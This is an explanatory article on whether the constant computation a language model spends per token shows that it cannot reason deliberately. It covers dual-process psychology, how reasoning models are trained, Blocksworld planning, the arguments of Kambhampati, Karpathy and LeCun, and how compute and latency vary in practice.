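# Constant response time and whether language models reason deliberately

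## What are System 1 and System 2, and how does a language model answer a question?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, each time computing how probable every possible next piece is. ChatGPT runs on such a model. Researchers disagree about whether these programs can reason. In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued that a program that spends the same time on every piece of text, however hard the question, cannot be doing principled reasoning. He likened it to what psychologists call System 1, which is fast and intuitive, rather than System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Understanding the dispute requires some psychology, some knowledge of how a model answers a question, and a definition of planning, a task on which Kambhampati's group has tested models since 2022.

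### Fast and slow thinking

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the terms System 1 and System 2 in *Of 2 Minds*, the first chapter of his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 works automatically and quickly, with little effort and no sense of control. System 2 gives attention to mental work that needs it, such as a complicated calculation.

Two arithmetic problems show the difference. Most adults know the answer to 2 + 2 as soon as they see it, and can't help knowing it. With 17 × 24, they immediately recognize a multiplication problem and know that 123 and 12,609 are implausible answers, but they reach 408 only through a series of steps, holding intermediate results in memory. This effort widens the pupils and raises the heart rate. It also interferes with other demanding tasks, so it is unsafe to attempt while turning left into dense traffic. Practice can make a hard task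 automatic, and Kahneman lists a chess master's strong move under System 1. He uses the two "systems" as a manner of speaking. For him, a sentence such as "System 2 calculates products" describes what effortful thinking is like, but doesn't explain how the mind calculates the product.

Kahneman took the terms from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. Stanovich later dropped them. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) uses "Type 1" and "Type 2" processes instead, partly because "System 1" sounds like a single system when the brain has many. More importantly, the paper separates the features that define each type from those that only tend to accompany it.

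Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing as thinking that requires working memory, the limited store in which a person keeps material while working on it. It also involves "cognitive decoupling", which means keeping a supposition apart from what one actually believes, as in a thought experiment. Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, and it makes minimal demands on working memory. They treat speed as a feature that accompanies the two types but doesn't define them. They treat the contrast between automatic and controlled thinking, which is close to what Kahneman means by effort, the same way. Type 2 processing is usually slow because working memory takes things in sequence. But Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to conclude from speed alone that a process is Type 1, and they note that people can also do Type 2 thinking quickly and casually.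 Both types can produce right answers.

Working out 17 × 24 counts as Type 2 processing because a person has to remember 340 (17 × 20) while calculating 68 (17 × 4). This may take half a minute, but slowness is only a usual consequence of Type 2 processing. Some psychologists doubt that there are two types, but AI researchers use the labels.

### Tokens, forward passes and the loop

Before a model can process a question, a separate program splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes byte pair encoding, the usual way of building the list of possible tokens. It starts with single characters, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats until the list reaches a preset size. Frequent strings therefore become single tokens, while rare ones are split into several.

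This method splits numbers haphazardly (710 may get its own token and 711 not), so some developers set a rule instead. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every number of one, two or three digits, so 408 is a single token. The first two generations of Meta's Llama models split it into 4, 0 and 8. How numbers are split affects how accurately a model does arithmetic. When Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, it got 75.6% right with the digits grouped in threes from the left, and 97.8% when commas forced grouping from the right, as in 8,302,080.

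The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer in turn recalculates every list, mixing in information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass.

Designers fix the number of layers when they build the model. Solar Open, a bilingual model, has 48 layers, represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers and has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers. It uses about 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token in each pass, according to the review *LLMs4All* (2025). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists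 a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so every forward pass ends in that many probabilities.

Once the model has given each token a probability, the software around it picks one. It either always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random, with more probable tokens more likely to be drawn. The software then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) describes the same loop, which repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

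We can use Kahneman's multiplication problem to follow the loop. Suppose the text is "17 × 24 =", each number and sign is one token, and the model has 36 layers.

In the shortest case, the model answers in one token. The four tokens go through the 36 layers, which produce a probability for each item in the vocabulary. If training has gone well, 408 has the highest probability, and wrong but plausible numbers such as 398 or 418 have noticeably lower ones. The software picks 408, and one more pass produces the end marker. The model gets from the question to 408 within a single pass.

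In the other case the model writes out steps first:

17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408.

If every number, sign and full stop counts as one token, that makes eighteen tokens and therefore eighteen forward passes, or 648 runs through a layer, compared with 36 for the direct answer. Later passes also have the earlier results in their input. When the model has to produce 68, the text already contains 340, and the pass that produces 408 starts from a text ending in "340 + 68 =", which is an easier problem than the original one. Errors carry forward too. If an early pass had produced 350, the later passes would have had 350 in their input. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, compare this use of the growing text to how people work through a mathematical problem on a notepad.

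### Reasoning traces and reasoning models

The text that a model writes before its answer is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model generates it in the same loop as the answer, and it may or may not record the computation that led to the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues prefer the term "derivational trace" because "reasoning trace" suggests that it does.

At first, users had to ask for traces. Adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to a question was often enough. Hagendorff and colleagues gave OpenAI's models 150 short mathematical problems, each worded to make a wrong answer tempting. One version of GPT-3 never wrote out steps unprompted but always did when the question ended with "Let's use algebra to solve this problem". The later ChatGPT models did so without being asked, ChatGPT-3.5 in 97% of its answers and ChatGPT-4 in 85%.

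A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a trace before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and the training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The first well-known case was o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024 and has since deprecated. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a math competition for strong American high-school students, with one attempt at each, while the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI showed users a model-written summary instead of the raw traces, and it did not publish how o1 worked.

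The Chinese company DeepSeek was more open about R1, which it released in January 2025. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out the training in detail, beginning with a preliminary model, R1-Zero. A template told this model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. For each question, R1-Zero wrote sixteen responses of up to 32,768 tokens each, a cap that DeepSeek later doubled. A program then gave each response a reward *r* for a correct final answer and for keeping to the format. Nothing in the reward depended on what the reasoning said. The training compared each response with the other fifteen:

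advantage of response *i* = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the sixteen responses are correct, and all keep to the format, the correct ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct responses and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. During this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens. They were often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started from several thousand readable traces and added a reward for staying in one language.

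The training does not alter the loop. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that R1 generates each token of the trace the same way a standard model would, and that only the probabilities of the tokens have changed. They are less sure about o1. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) guessed that o1 might also run an additional procedure while answering, one that scaled with the problem.

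Long chains of reasoning tokens soon became the normal way for models to do arithmetic. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested eight leading models on nine kinds of numerical task and found that they relied heavily on these chains.

AI researchers use the psychologists' labels differently. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a System 1 model as one that responds directly, without showing intermediate steps, and a System 2 model as one that writes out a reasoning process and solves the task step by step. By that standard, the same model can fall under either label, depending on whether it answers 17 × 24 with "408" or with three lines of working. The label depends on whether steps appear in the text, whereas Evans and Stanovich's distinction depends on whether the process needs working memory.

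### Planning and Blocksworld

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a given goal. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, uses the standard definition from AI research. A state is a list of the facts that hold. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, the facts it adds to the list or deletes from it. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold just before that action and the goal holds at the end.

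Much of the testing uses Blocksworld, a toy problem in which a single hand stacks blocks on a table. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
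| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y and clear; Y is no longer clear; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |

Take three blocks, with A and B on the table and C on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan reaches it:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
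5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

No shorter plan exists, since all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. The order is the hard part, because starting with either of the goal's two parts means undoing some of the work later. Someone who clears C away and puts A on B first cannot then pick up B, because A is on top of it. Someone who starts by putting B on C needs only two actions, but C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a tower of three. The plan above avoids this by first moving C to the table, although the goal does not ask for C to be there.

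Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because a program can compare each action in turn with the table. Valmeekam and colleagues rely on this. They give the model the rules, the starting state and the goal in plain English, use software to convert its reply into formal actions, and run those through a plan checker. The group has repeatedly tested new models on a set of 600 problems, with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps.

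A language model writes its plan with the same loop that produced 408. If it answers without a trace, it has to commit to the first action, "unstack C from A", before it has written any of the other five.

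## What is the argument from constant response time?

In *Position*, a 2024 paper about planning, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that a system with a constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". The argument takes up one sentence and a footnote, and supports their main claim that language models can't produce or check plans by themselves but are useful as a source of ideas for plans.

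The words "on its own" limit the sentence about constant time to a model working without separate programs to check its plans. Kambhampati and colleagues propose a setup called LLM-Modulo, in which a model guesses a plan, such programs check it, and the model tries again with their criticisms added to its input. This setup can take longer on a hard problem because it may need more rounds before a plan passes.

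### What the argument denies

In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Kambhampati had already denied that language models do principled reasoning, though he didn't mention the time per token. A revised version, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), explains that the term excludes right answers that come from memory or from spotting a pattern. A shortcut counts as reasoning only if whoever takes it can also establish that the result is correct, so a guess followed by a proof would count.

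Kambhampati's example is the job-interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who heard it had to work out an answer, but today a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has practiced on lists of interview questions. An interviewer can't easily tell from the answer alone whether the candidate worked it out or remembered it. Kambhampati thinks the same difficulty arises with language models, which train on far more text than any candidate could read.

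He believes that models do "approximate retrieval" instead. Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a model rebuilds a likely answer word by word, so it can't guarantee to reproduce a text from its training data. In 2023 he based this view on how models are built and trained, and on tests in which GPT-4's planning scores collapsed when his group renamed the actions and objects.

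If a model only retrieves, the difficulty of a problem shouldn't make a difference. Kambhampati and colleagues use this point to argue against expecting models to correct their own mistakes. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, as with Blocksworld plans, but that helps only a system that carries out the check. They report that GPT-4 was no better at checking than at finding solutions to a graph-coloring puzzle, in which connected points must have different colors.

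The timing argument doesn't depend on any test score. Kambhampati also writes that principled reasoning often involves hard search, and search takes longer when there is more to search through. A system that never takes longer would therefore seem not to be searching.

### The yes/no question in the footnote

In the footnote, Kambhampati and colleagues ask the reader to imagine giving a language model a yes/no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. They call the problem semi-decidable and ask whether the model would take longer to answer it.

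First-order logic is a formal language for statements about things, their properties and their relations, including statements about "every" thing or "some" thing. A theorem follows from a set of statements if it is true in every possible situation where all those statements are true. Some cases are easy, such as deducing that A is red from "every block on the table is red" and "A is a block on the table", which takes a couple of steps.

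A general method for finding such proofs is to check every possible proof, shortest first. If the theorem follows, it has a finite proof, and the search will eventually reach it. If the theorem doesn't follow, the search never ends. This makes the problem "semi-decidable", meaning that some procedure always reaches "yes" when the right answer is yes, but may run forever when the right answer is no.

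Suppose the statements are "Ann is a person" and "every person has a parent who is a person", and the question is whether somebody must be their own parent. A program that keeps drawing conclusions will derive a parent for Ann, then a parent for that parent, and so on forever. A reader quickly sees that the answer is no, and a better program could reach that answer too. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can stop with the right answer for every question of this kind.

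Nobody can therefore calculate a safe time limit from the length of the question. If they could, a program could search until time ran out, answer "no" if it had found no proof, and always be right, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible. So some short questions need enormously long searches. This makes entailment a good choice for Kambhampati's purpose, because no fixed amount of time is enough for a procedure to find every proof.

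Because the answer is a single token, "yes" or "no", the model can't get more computation by writing a longer answer. It has one forward pass, whether the proof has two steps or two million. It will answer in either case, and may often be right, but it can't have run the search for every question.

### The argument in steps

Kambhampati and colleagues don't set out their premises. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

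1. A language model does the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is.
2. It answers a yes/no question with one token, so it does the same amount of computation for a hard question as for an easy one.
3. *Unstated:* a system that does principled reasoning does more computation on harder problems.
4. Therefore, a language model that answers a yes/no question is not doing principled reasoning.

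Kambhampati and colleagues write about time, but the steps above refer to computation because elapsed time also depends on the chips and how busy they are, neither of which affects whether a model is reasoning or guessing.

The argument depends mostly on its unstated premise, which can mean two things. It may mean that no fixed amount of computation is enough for every problem of a certain kind. This is true of entailment in first-order logic, and the footnote supports it. Or the premise may mean that a system is reasoning only if its computation rises and falls with the difficulty of each problem it gets. That is a much stronger claim, and some very simple programs are counterexamples to it.

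A logic question about three statements, each either true or false, involves eight possible combinations. A program can find out whether a conclusion follows by checking them for one where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If it always checks all eight, it does the same work on an easy question as on a hard one of the same length. This method is also provably correct, which is what Kambhampati asks of principled reasoning. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and thirty statements have more than a billion. A program limited to constant computation can therefore use this method on small questions, but not on questions of unlimited size.

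Kambhampati could answer that language models don't run procedures of this sort, even on small problems. He may be right, but the timing doesn't establish it. Showing that would require evidence from the models' answers or internal workings.

### Karpathy and LeCun on the same premise

Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, started from the same fact about tokens in a talk at a Microsoft conference in May 2023. He asked the audience to consider how a person would write that California has 53 times as many people as Alaska. The writer knows that they don't remember the figures, looks them up (39.2 million and 0.74 million), divides one by the other on a calculator, checks that 53 sounds reasonable, and perhaps rewrites a clumsy phrase. A model trained on the finished sentence is given only its tokens, which contain none of this work. In his slides, *State of GPT* (Karpathy, 2023), he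 wrote that models "spend the ~same amount of compute on every token".

Karpathy said these models had about 80 layers, which he thought was not very much, and warned against expecting the answer to a very complicated question in a single token. He liked to say that models "need tokens to think", so he advised users to get them to spread their reasoning over more tokens, for instance by asking them to show their working. He compared System 1 to a model that is just sampling tokens, and described several techniques as ways of recreating System 2. One of them, Tree of Thoughts, uses ordinary program code to track several partial answers, score them and continue with the best. In a general-audience talk that November, *Intro to Large Language Models*, Karpathy (2023) still classed the models of the day as System 1 only.

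Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in a 2024 interview. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the reasoning in language models "very, very primitive" and says one can tell because the computation per token is constant. He also gives a way to calculate the total:

computation for an answer = computation per token × number of tokens in the answer

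In his account, a language model's response time is the same whether the question is simple, complicated or impossible to answer. People, by contrast, spend more time on harder problems.

LeCun uses driving and chess to connect this to System 1 and System 2. An experienced driver can hold a conversation at the wheel, and a strong chess player can beat a weak one without much thought, but against an equal the same player has to consider options and does better with more time. He says language models can't do this second kind of thinking. When Fridman asks whether this is a fundamental flaw, LeCun says yes.

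To fix this, LeCun proposes a system that would form an internal representation of a possible answer and use a second network to score how badly that answer fits the question. The system would adjust the representation step by step to improve the fit, and turn it into text only at the end. Harder questions could get more steps. LeCun expected systems that plan their answers to have a very different design from today's language models. DeepSeek's R1, released less than a year later, instead kept the ordinary token-by-token loop and wrote more text before answering.

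LeCun's formula also allows total computation to change with the question if the number of tokens can change, a possibility that the footnote's yes/no question rules out. His argument works against a model that doesn't write longer answers to harder questions, but it applies less well to one that does.

### Three conclusions

These writers use constant computation per token to support conclusions of very different strength:

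- A model can't solve arbitrarily hard problems in one token.
- A model doesn't do principled reasoning on any problem.
- A model is a System 1.

The limit on arbitrarily hard problems is the easiest to defend. SHA-1, a published recipe for scrambling data, gives an example without any logic in it. It turns a short sentence into a string of forty characters through 80 rounds of simple operations, each starting from the result of the previous one. Someone could apply SHA-1 to a sentence, reapply it to each result until it has been applied 500 times, and ask whether the last character is a digit. The answer is one token, but nobody knows a way to get it reliably without working through 40,000 rounds in order, and a model with 36 layers can't fit nearly that many into one pass.

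The model could still guess. Ten of the sixteen possible characters are digits, so a model that always answered "yes" would be right about 62% of the time without working out the answer. This is a very simple example of Kambhampati's distinction between giving a right answer and reasoning.

Karpathy's warning about complicated questions is about this limit. The limit also implies that if a model reliably gets a kind of problem right in a single pass, that kind of problem needs no more computation than one pass contains, however much thought it takes a person.

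The claim that a model never does principled reasoning is much bigger, and it requires the stronger reading of the unstated premise. We can't infer from a model's failure on 500 rounds of SHA-1 how it got 408 from 17 × 24. It might have recalled the product from its training data or combined 340 and 68 somewhere in its layers, and either would take one pass. Kambhampati and colleagues make this bigger claim when they write "cannot possibly". They have other evidence for it, including the planning tests, so it could be true even if the timing argument doesn't prove it.

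Calling a model a System 1 requires a further step, because a constant response time isn't necessarily a fast one. A model on very slow hardware could take an hour over every token, and the time would still be constant. Even if the model were fast, that wouldn't settle the question for Evans and Stanovich, whose definition depends on working memory. In the same talk in which he likened token sampling to System 1, Karpathy said models have a large and nearly perfect working memory, meaning the text in their context window.

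Kambhampati and colleagues call language models a "giant pseudo System 1" because of how the models are trained and how they operate. They mention constant response time in the next sentence, as a further consideration rather than the basis for the label. By "pseudo System 1" they mean something like a huge external memory that people can consult but whose contents may be false. They describe this picture as informal. LeCun connects constant response time to the distinction between System 1 and System 2 more closely, because he thinks language models lack System 2's ability to devote more resources to harder problems.

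### The footnote's reply to chain of thought

The argument applies only when the model answers straight away, but the model could write out its steps first. If it wrote 1,000 tokens on a hard theorem and 20 on an easy one, it would do roughly fifty times as much computation on the hard one.

Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this in the same footnote, where they write that using chain-of-thought prompts or training on step-by-step data is "essentially changing the nature of the original prompt/training".

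They don't elaborate, but Kambhampati's other writing suggests the reasons for both halves of the reply. On prompts, his 2023 column compares models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. When a person who knows the right answer keeps prompting a model until it gives that answer, he credits the person. That complaint is about repeated hints, while the footnote also covers an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" that a user adds once, before seeing any answer.

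Kambhampati argues that a model trained on planning problems and their solutions may guess better plans, but that this turns planning into retrieval from memory. He compares this to how practice moves a human skill from System 2 to System 1. On this view, such a model may produce steps that look like reasoning because it has seen similar steps before.

Given this reply, the argument applies to a model that receives only the question and has not been specially trained to write out steps.

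## Is the time per token really constant?

Kambhampati and colleagues' argument starts from a claim about the time a model takes, which can be measured in several ways: the number of arithmetic operations per token, the clock time per token, the wait before the first token, or the time for the whole answer. In a standard model, only the number of operations per token is close to constant, and even that rises slowly as the text gets longer.

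| Quantity | What changes it |
|---|---|
| Operations per token | The size of the model and the length of the text so far |
| Clock time per token | The operations, the chips, the number of other users and any speed-up methods |
| Time to first token | The length of the prompt, the queue, and whether the server has already processed the same opening text |
| Time for the whole answer | All of these, and the number of tokens in the answer |

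### Counting operations

An operation here means one multiplication or one addition. In a forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by another number once per token and adds the result to a running total, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this rule to estimate the compute needed for training in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

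The model also has to mix in information from earlier tokens, a step known as attention. In every layer, it compares the new token's list of numbers with a list for each earlier token to work out how relevant that token is. It then adds up the earlier tokens' information, giving more weight to the relevant ones. Comparing and adding up each take one multiplication and one addition for every number in the list. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, combines the two costs, which for a standard model gives:

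operations per token ≈ 2N + 4 × layers × width × context length

The width is the length of each token's list of numbers, and the context length is the number of tokens so far. Kaplan and colleagues use a factor of 2 where Erdil uses 4. The 2 fits an average over a whole text, because a token has, on average, half of the text before it. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, halves its estimate of attention compute for this reason. Erdil's 4 is right for a new token at the end, which has the whole text before it.

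Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Applying the parameters takes about 140 billion operations per token, whatever the length of the text. Each token of context adds 4 × 80 × 8,192 operations, or about 2.6 million.

| Context length | Parameters | Attention | Total operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 140 billion | 2.6 billion | 143 billion |
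| 10,000 tokens | 140 billion | 26 billion | 166 billion |
| 100,000 tokens | 140 billion | 262 billion | 402 billion |

For short texts, the computation per token barely changes. When a model works out 17 × 24 in eighteen tokens, the last token has seventeen more tokens of context than the first. In a model of this size, that extra context adds about 45 million operations, or 0.03%. Attention takes as many operations as the parameters only when the context reaches about 53,000 tokens.

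The formula has no term for difficulty. A model does 166 billion operations for each token of its answer when it copies the title of a 10,000-token document, and about 140 billion when it judges a difficult theorem stated in two sentences.

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, counted the operations in Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model. They report that any input of 17 tokens takes exactly 109,243,372,873 operations. Their examples include a request to explain renewable energy and a request for a number whose square equals four times its double minus twelve. That is about 6.4 billion operations per token, which is what the 2N rule predicts for a model with 3.2 billion parameters. They write that most of the computation comes from the part that grows with the square of the input's length, but for an input this short that part is a tiny fraction of the total.

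Some models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them. N in the formula then counts only the parameters used for each token. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, N is 5.1 billion, which gives about 10 billion operations per token. The router usually picks the same number of experts every time. As *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this means every token gets the same amount of expert computation, even if some tokens are harder than others.

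### Why clock time varies

The same number of operations can take very different amounts of time. To produce a token, a chip has to read the parameters from memory as well as do the arithmetic. Erdil's simplest model assumes that the chip does both at once, so the slower one sets the pace:

time per token = the longer of (time to read the parameters) and (time to do the arithmetic for all users)

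At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, needs about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes of memory. With the model split across two H100s, reading the parameters alone takes about 21 milliseconds per token. Adding chips shortens the reading time, but the chips have to exchange results in every layer, and eventually the communication delays outweigh the gain. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B would run fastest on about 26 H100s, at up to 234 tokens per second, or roughly 4 milliseconds per token. The fastest commercial service on Nvidia hardware that Erdil cites ran at about 150 tokens per second.

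The time per token also depends on how many other people are using the server, so the same question can take longer at a busy time of day. Since reading the parameters takes so long, servers usually produce tokens for many users in one batch and read the parameters once for all of them. Up to a certain batch size, extra users hardly slow anything down. Beyond that size, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and everyone waits longer for each token.

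The time to the first token depends on other things, including how long the model takes to process the prompt. The model can process many prompt tokens at once, but it has to write the answer one token at a time. *Not All Loops Cost the Same* (Du, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which prompts averaged 796 tokens and answers fewer than five, so the prompts accounted for over 99% of the work. The paper's measure of time to first token includes the time a request spends in the queue.

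Servers also cache the intermediate results for every token they process, so they don't have to reprocess the earlier text for each new token. If many prompts open with the same instructions, a server can reuse the cached results for those instructions too. It may then start answering a long prompt sooner than a shorter new one if it has already processed part of the long prompt.

The time for the whole answer depends mostly on its length. If a model takes half a second to start and 20 milliseconds for each later token, it needs about 0.9 seconds for 20 tokens and 20 seconds for 1,000. Reasoning models can therefore take much longer than other models without being slower per token.

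Finally, a system may use routing, in which software sends some requests to a small, fast model and others to a larger or slower one. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for engineers, covers systems that base this choice on the fast model's confidence. Roitman gives times of 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision for specialized decision models and half a second to five seconds for language models. A system with a good router would spend more time on harder questions even if each of its models did constant work per token.

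### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, a popular way to speed up generation, makes clock time depend on the text. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single forward pass. This saves time because a model can process several known tokens almost as quickly as one. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token that fails the check and replaces that token, and the process repeats from there.

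Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, designed the check to leave the large model's probabilities unchanged. A drafted token stays if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small model did. Otherwise, its chance of staying is the large model's probability divided by the small model's. If the token is rejected, the software draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large model did.

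Suppose the text is "17 × 24 =". The large model gives 408 a probability of 80% and 398 a probability of 20%, while the small model gives each 50%. Half the time the small model drafts 408, which the software always keeps. The other half of the time it drafts 398, which the software keeps with a probability of 20 ÷ 50, or 40%, so 398 is kept in 20% of all cases. In the remaining 30%, the software replaces 398 with 408, the only token with a lower probability in the small model than in the large one. The final result is 408 in 80% of cases and 398 in 20%, matching the large model's probabilities.

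The speed depends on how often the large model accepts the drafts. If it accepts each token with probability α and the small model drafts γ tokens at a time, then:

average tokens per pass of the large model = (1 − α^(γ+1)) ÷ (1 − α)

If the acceptance rate α is the same for every token, a pass with five drafted tokens yields 4.7 tokens on average when α is 90%, and about 2 when α is 50%. Predictable text therefore comes out more than twice as fast, even though drafting doesn't change the large model's probabilities.

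Leviathan and colleagues show a 38-token sentence about Japan's Nikkei stock index that took nine passes of the large model instead of 38. With a larger model, T5-XXL, they got answers two to three times as fast. They estimated a speed-up of 1.25 times for English-to-German translation even when the draft came from a simple table that guesses each token from the one before it. Someone timing that system would see some words arrive sooner than others only because the table had guessed them correctly.

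The method saves time but not operations. The large model has to process all five drafted tokens, plus the position after them, even if it rejects the first. At a 90% acceptance rate, it performs 1.3 times the usual number of operations per token the user receives, not counting the small model's work. At 50%, it performs about three times the usual number. So less predictable text gets more computation, but the extra goes into drafts that the software throws away.

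The difficulty of a text doesn't always determine how predictable it is. A list of random digits takes no thought to write, but a small model can't predict it. A famous proof may be hard to follow but easy to predict, because the same wording appears in many textbooks.

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, found that the time OpenAI's models took to produce a fixed number of tokens had begun to depend on the request. They timed the first 100 tokens of answers from different releases of GPT-4. Easy requests included counting from 1 to 100, and hard ones included writing a program to check whether a number is prime. The June 2023 release was equally fast on both. Preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo were about 10% faster on easy requests than on hard ones, and the official release of April 2024 was twice as fast on easy requests.

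Carlini and Nasr couldn't tell which technique OpenAI was using. Of eleven speed-up methods they compared, eight, including speculative decoding, make the timing depend on the text. Even so, their result means that a leading model's response time, measured by the clock, already varied in the year Kambhampati and colleagues published their argument.

However, speculative decoding makes no difference to the yes/no question in their footnote. The large model has to run at least once, and a one-token answer needs only one run, so speculative decoding can't reduce the number of runs. For that question, the argument holds as well as it did before, provided each run involves the same amount of computation.

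### Models that vary the computation itself

Some designs vary how much computation a token gets. Alex Graves proposed an early one, adaptive computation time, in 2016 for recurrent networks, an older kind of network that processes text one item at a time. After each step of computation, the network produces a number between 0 and 1, and it moves on to the next item once these numbers add up to about 1. Training includes a small penalty for every extra step, which Graves called the ponder cost, so the network learns to use more steps only where they improve its predictions.

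On artificial tasks such as addition and sorting, Graves found that the number of steps adapted to the problem. On text from Wikipedia, the network used more steps at the spaces between words and at the ends of sentences, where the next character is harder to predict. The Universal Transformer (2019) later used the same stopping method to set how many times a layer repeats. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) contrasts this approach with chain of thought, which keeps the depth per token fixed and produces more tokens.

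Early exit applies a similar idea to an ordinary stack of layers. If the model can already make a confident prediction partway up, it skips the remaining layers. This usually requires special training, and the skipped layers might have changed the prediction. Skipping layers also leaves gaps in the cache, and later tokens may need the missing results. A common fix is to use the deepest results available for the earlier token.

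In *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024), a router scores the tokens in a text, and only a preset number of them go through a layer's computation, while the rest skip it. The models matched the performance of standard ones trained with the same amount of compute, and could be more than 50% faster when generating text. Computation varies between tokens, but the total is fixed in advance, so a hard passage gets no more than an easy passage of the same length.

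### Do the extra steps follow difficulty?

A recurrent-depth model runs the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two of its eight layers take in the text, four can run in a loop, and two produce the probabilities. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The number of loops varied at random during training, so the model can run with few or many.

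Harder tests generally needed more loops. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short description, Huginn came close to its best score with 8 loops. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it got none right with one loop and about 35% to 42% with 32, depending on how strict the grading was about the answer's format. Huginn also benefited from more loops when the prompt gave it more text to use. On the same science questions, scores stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, and after about 32 when it also included 25 to 50 worked examples.

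Those results come from setting the number of loops by hand. Geiping and colleagues also let the number vary from token to token, stopping as soon as another loop barely changed the probabilities. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the model used an average of 3.5 more loops for moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. The moral questions ask whether a character in a short story did something clearly wrong, which most people would find easier than high-school mathematics.

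One possible reason is that the rule measures how quickly the prediction for each token settles, and a mathematical answer contains many symbols that are easy to predict from the ones before. A settled prediction can also be wrong. Geiping and colleagues describe Huginn as a proof of concept, and it scored 31% on MMLU as a whole, where guessing would give 25%. Stopping early lowered its conversation score only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56 out of 10.

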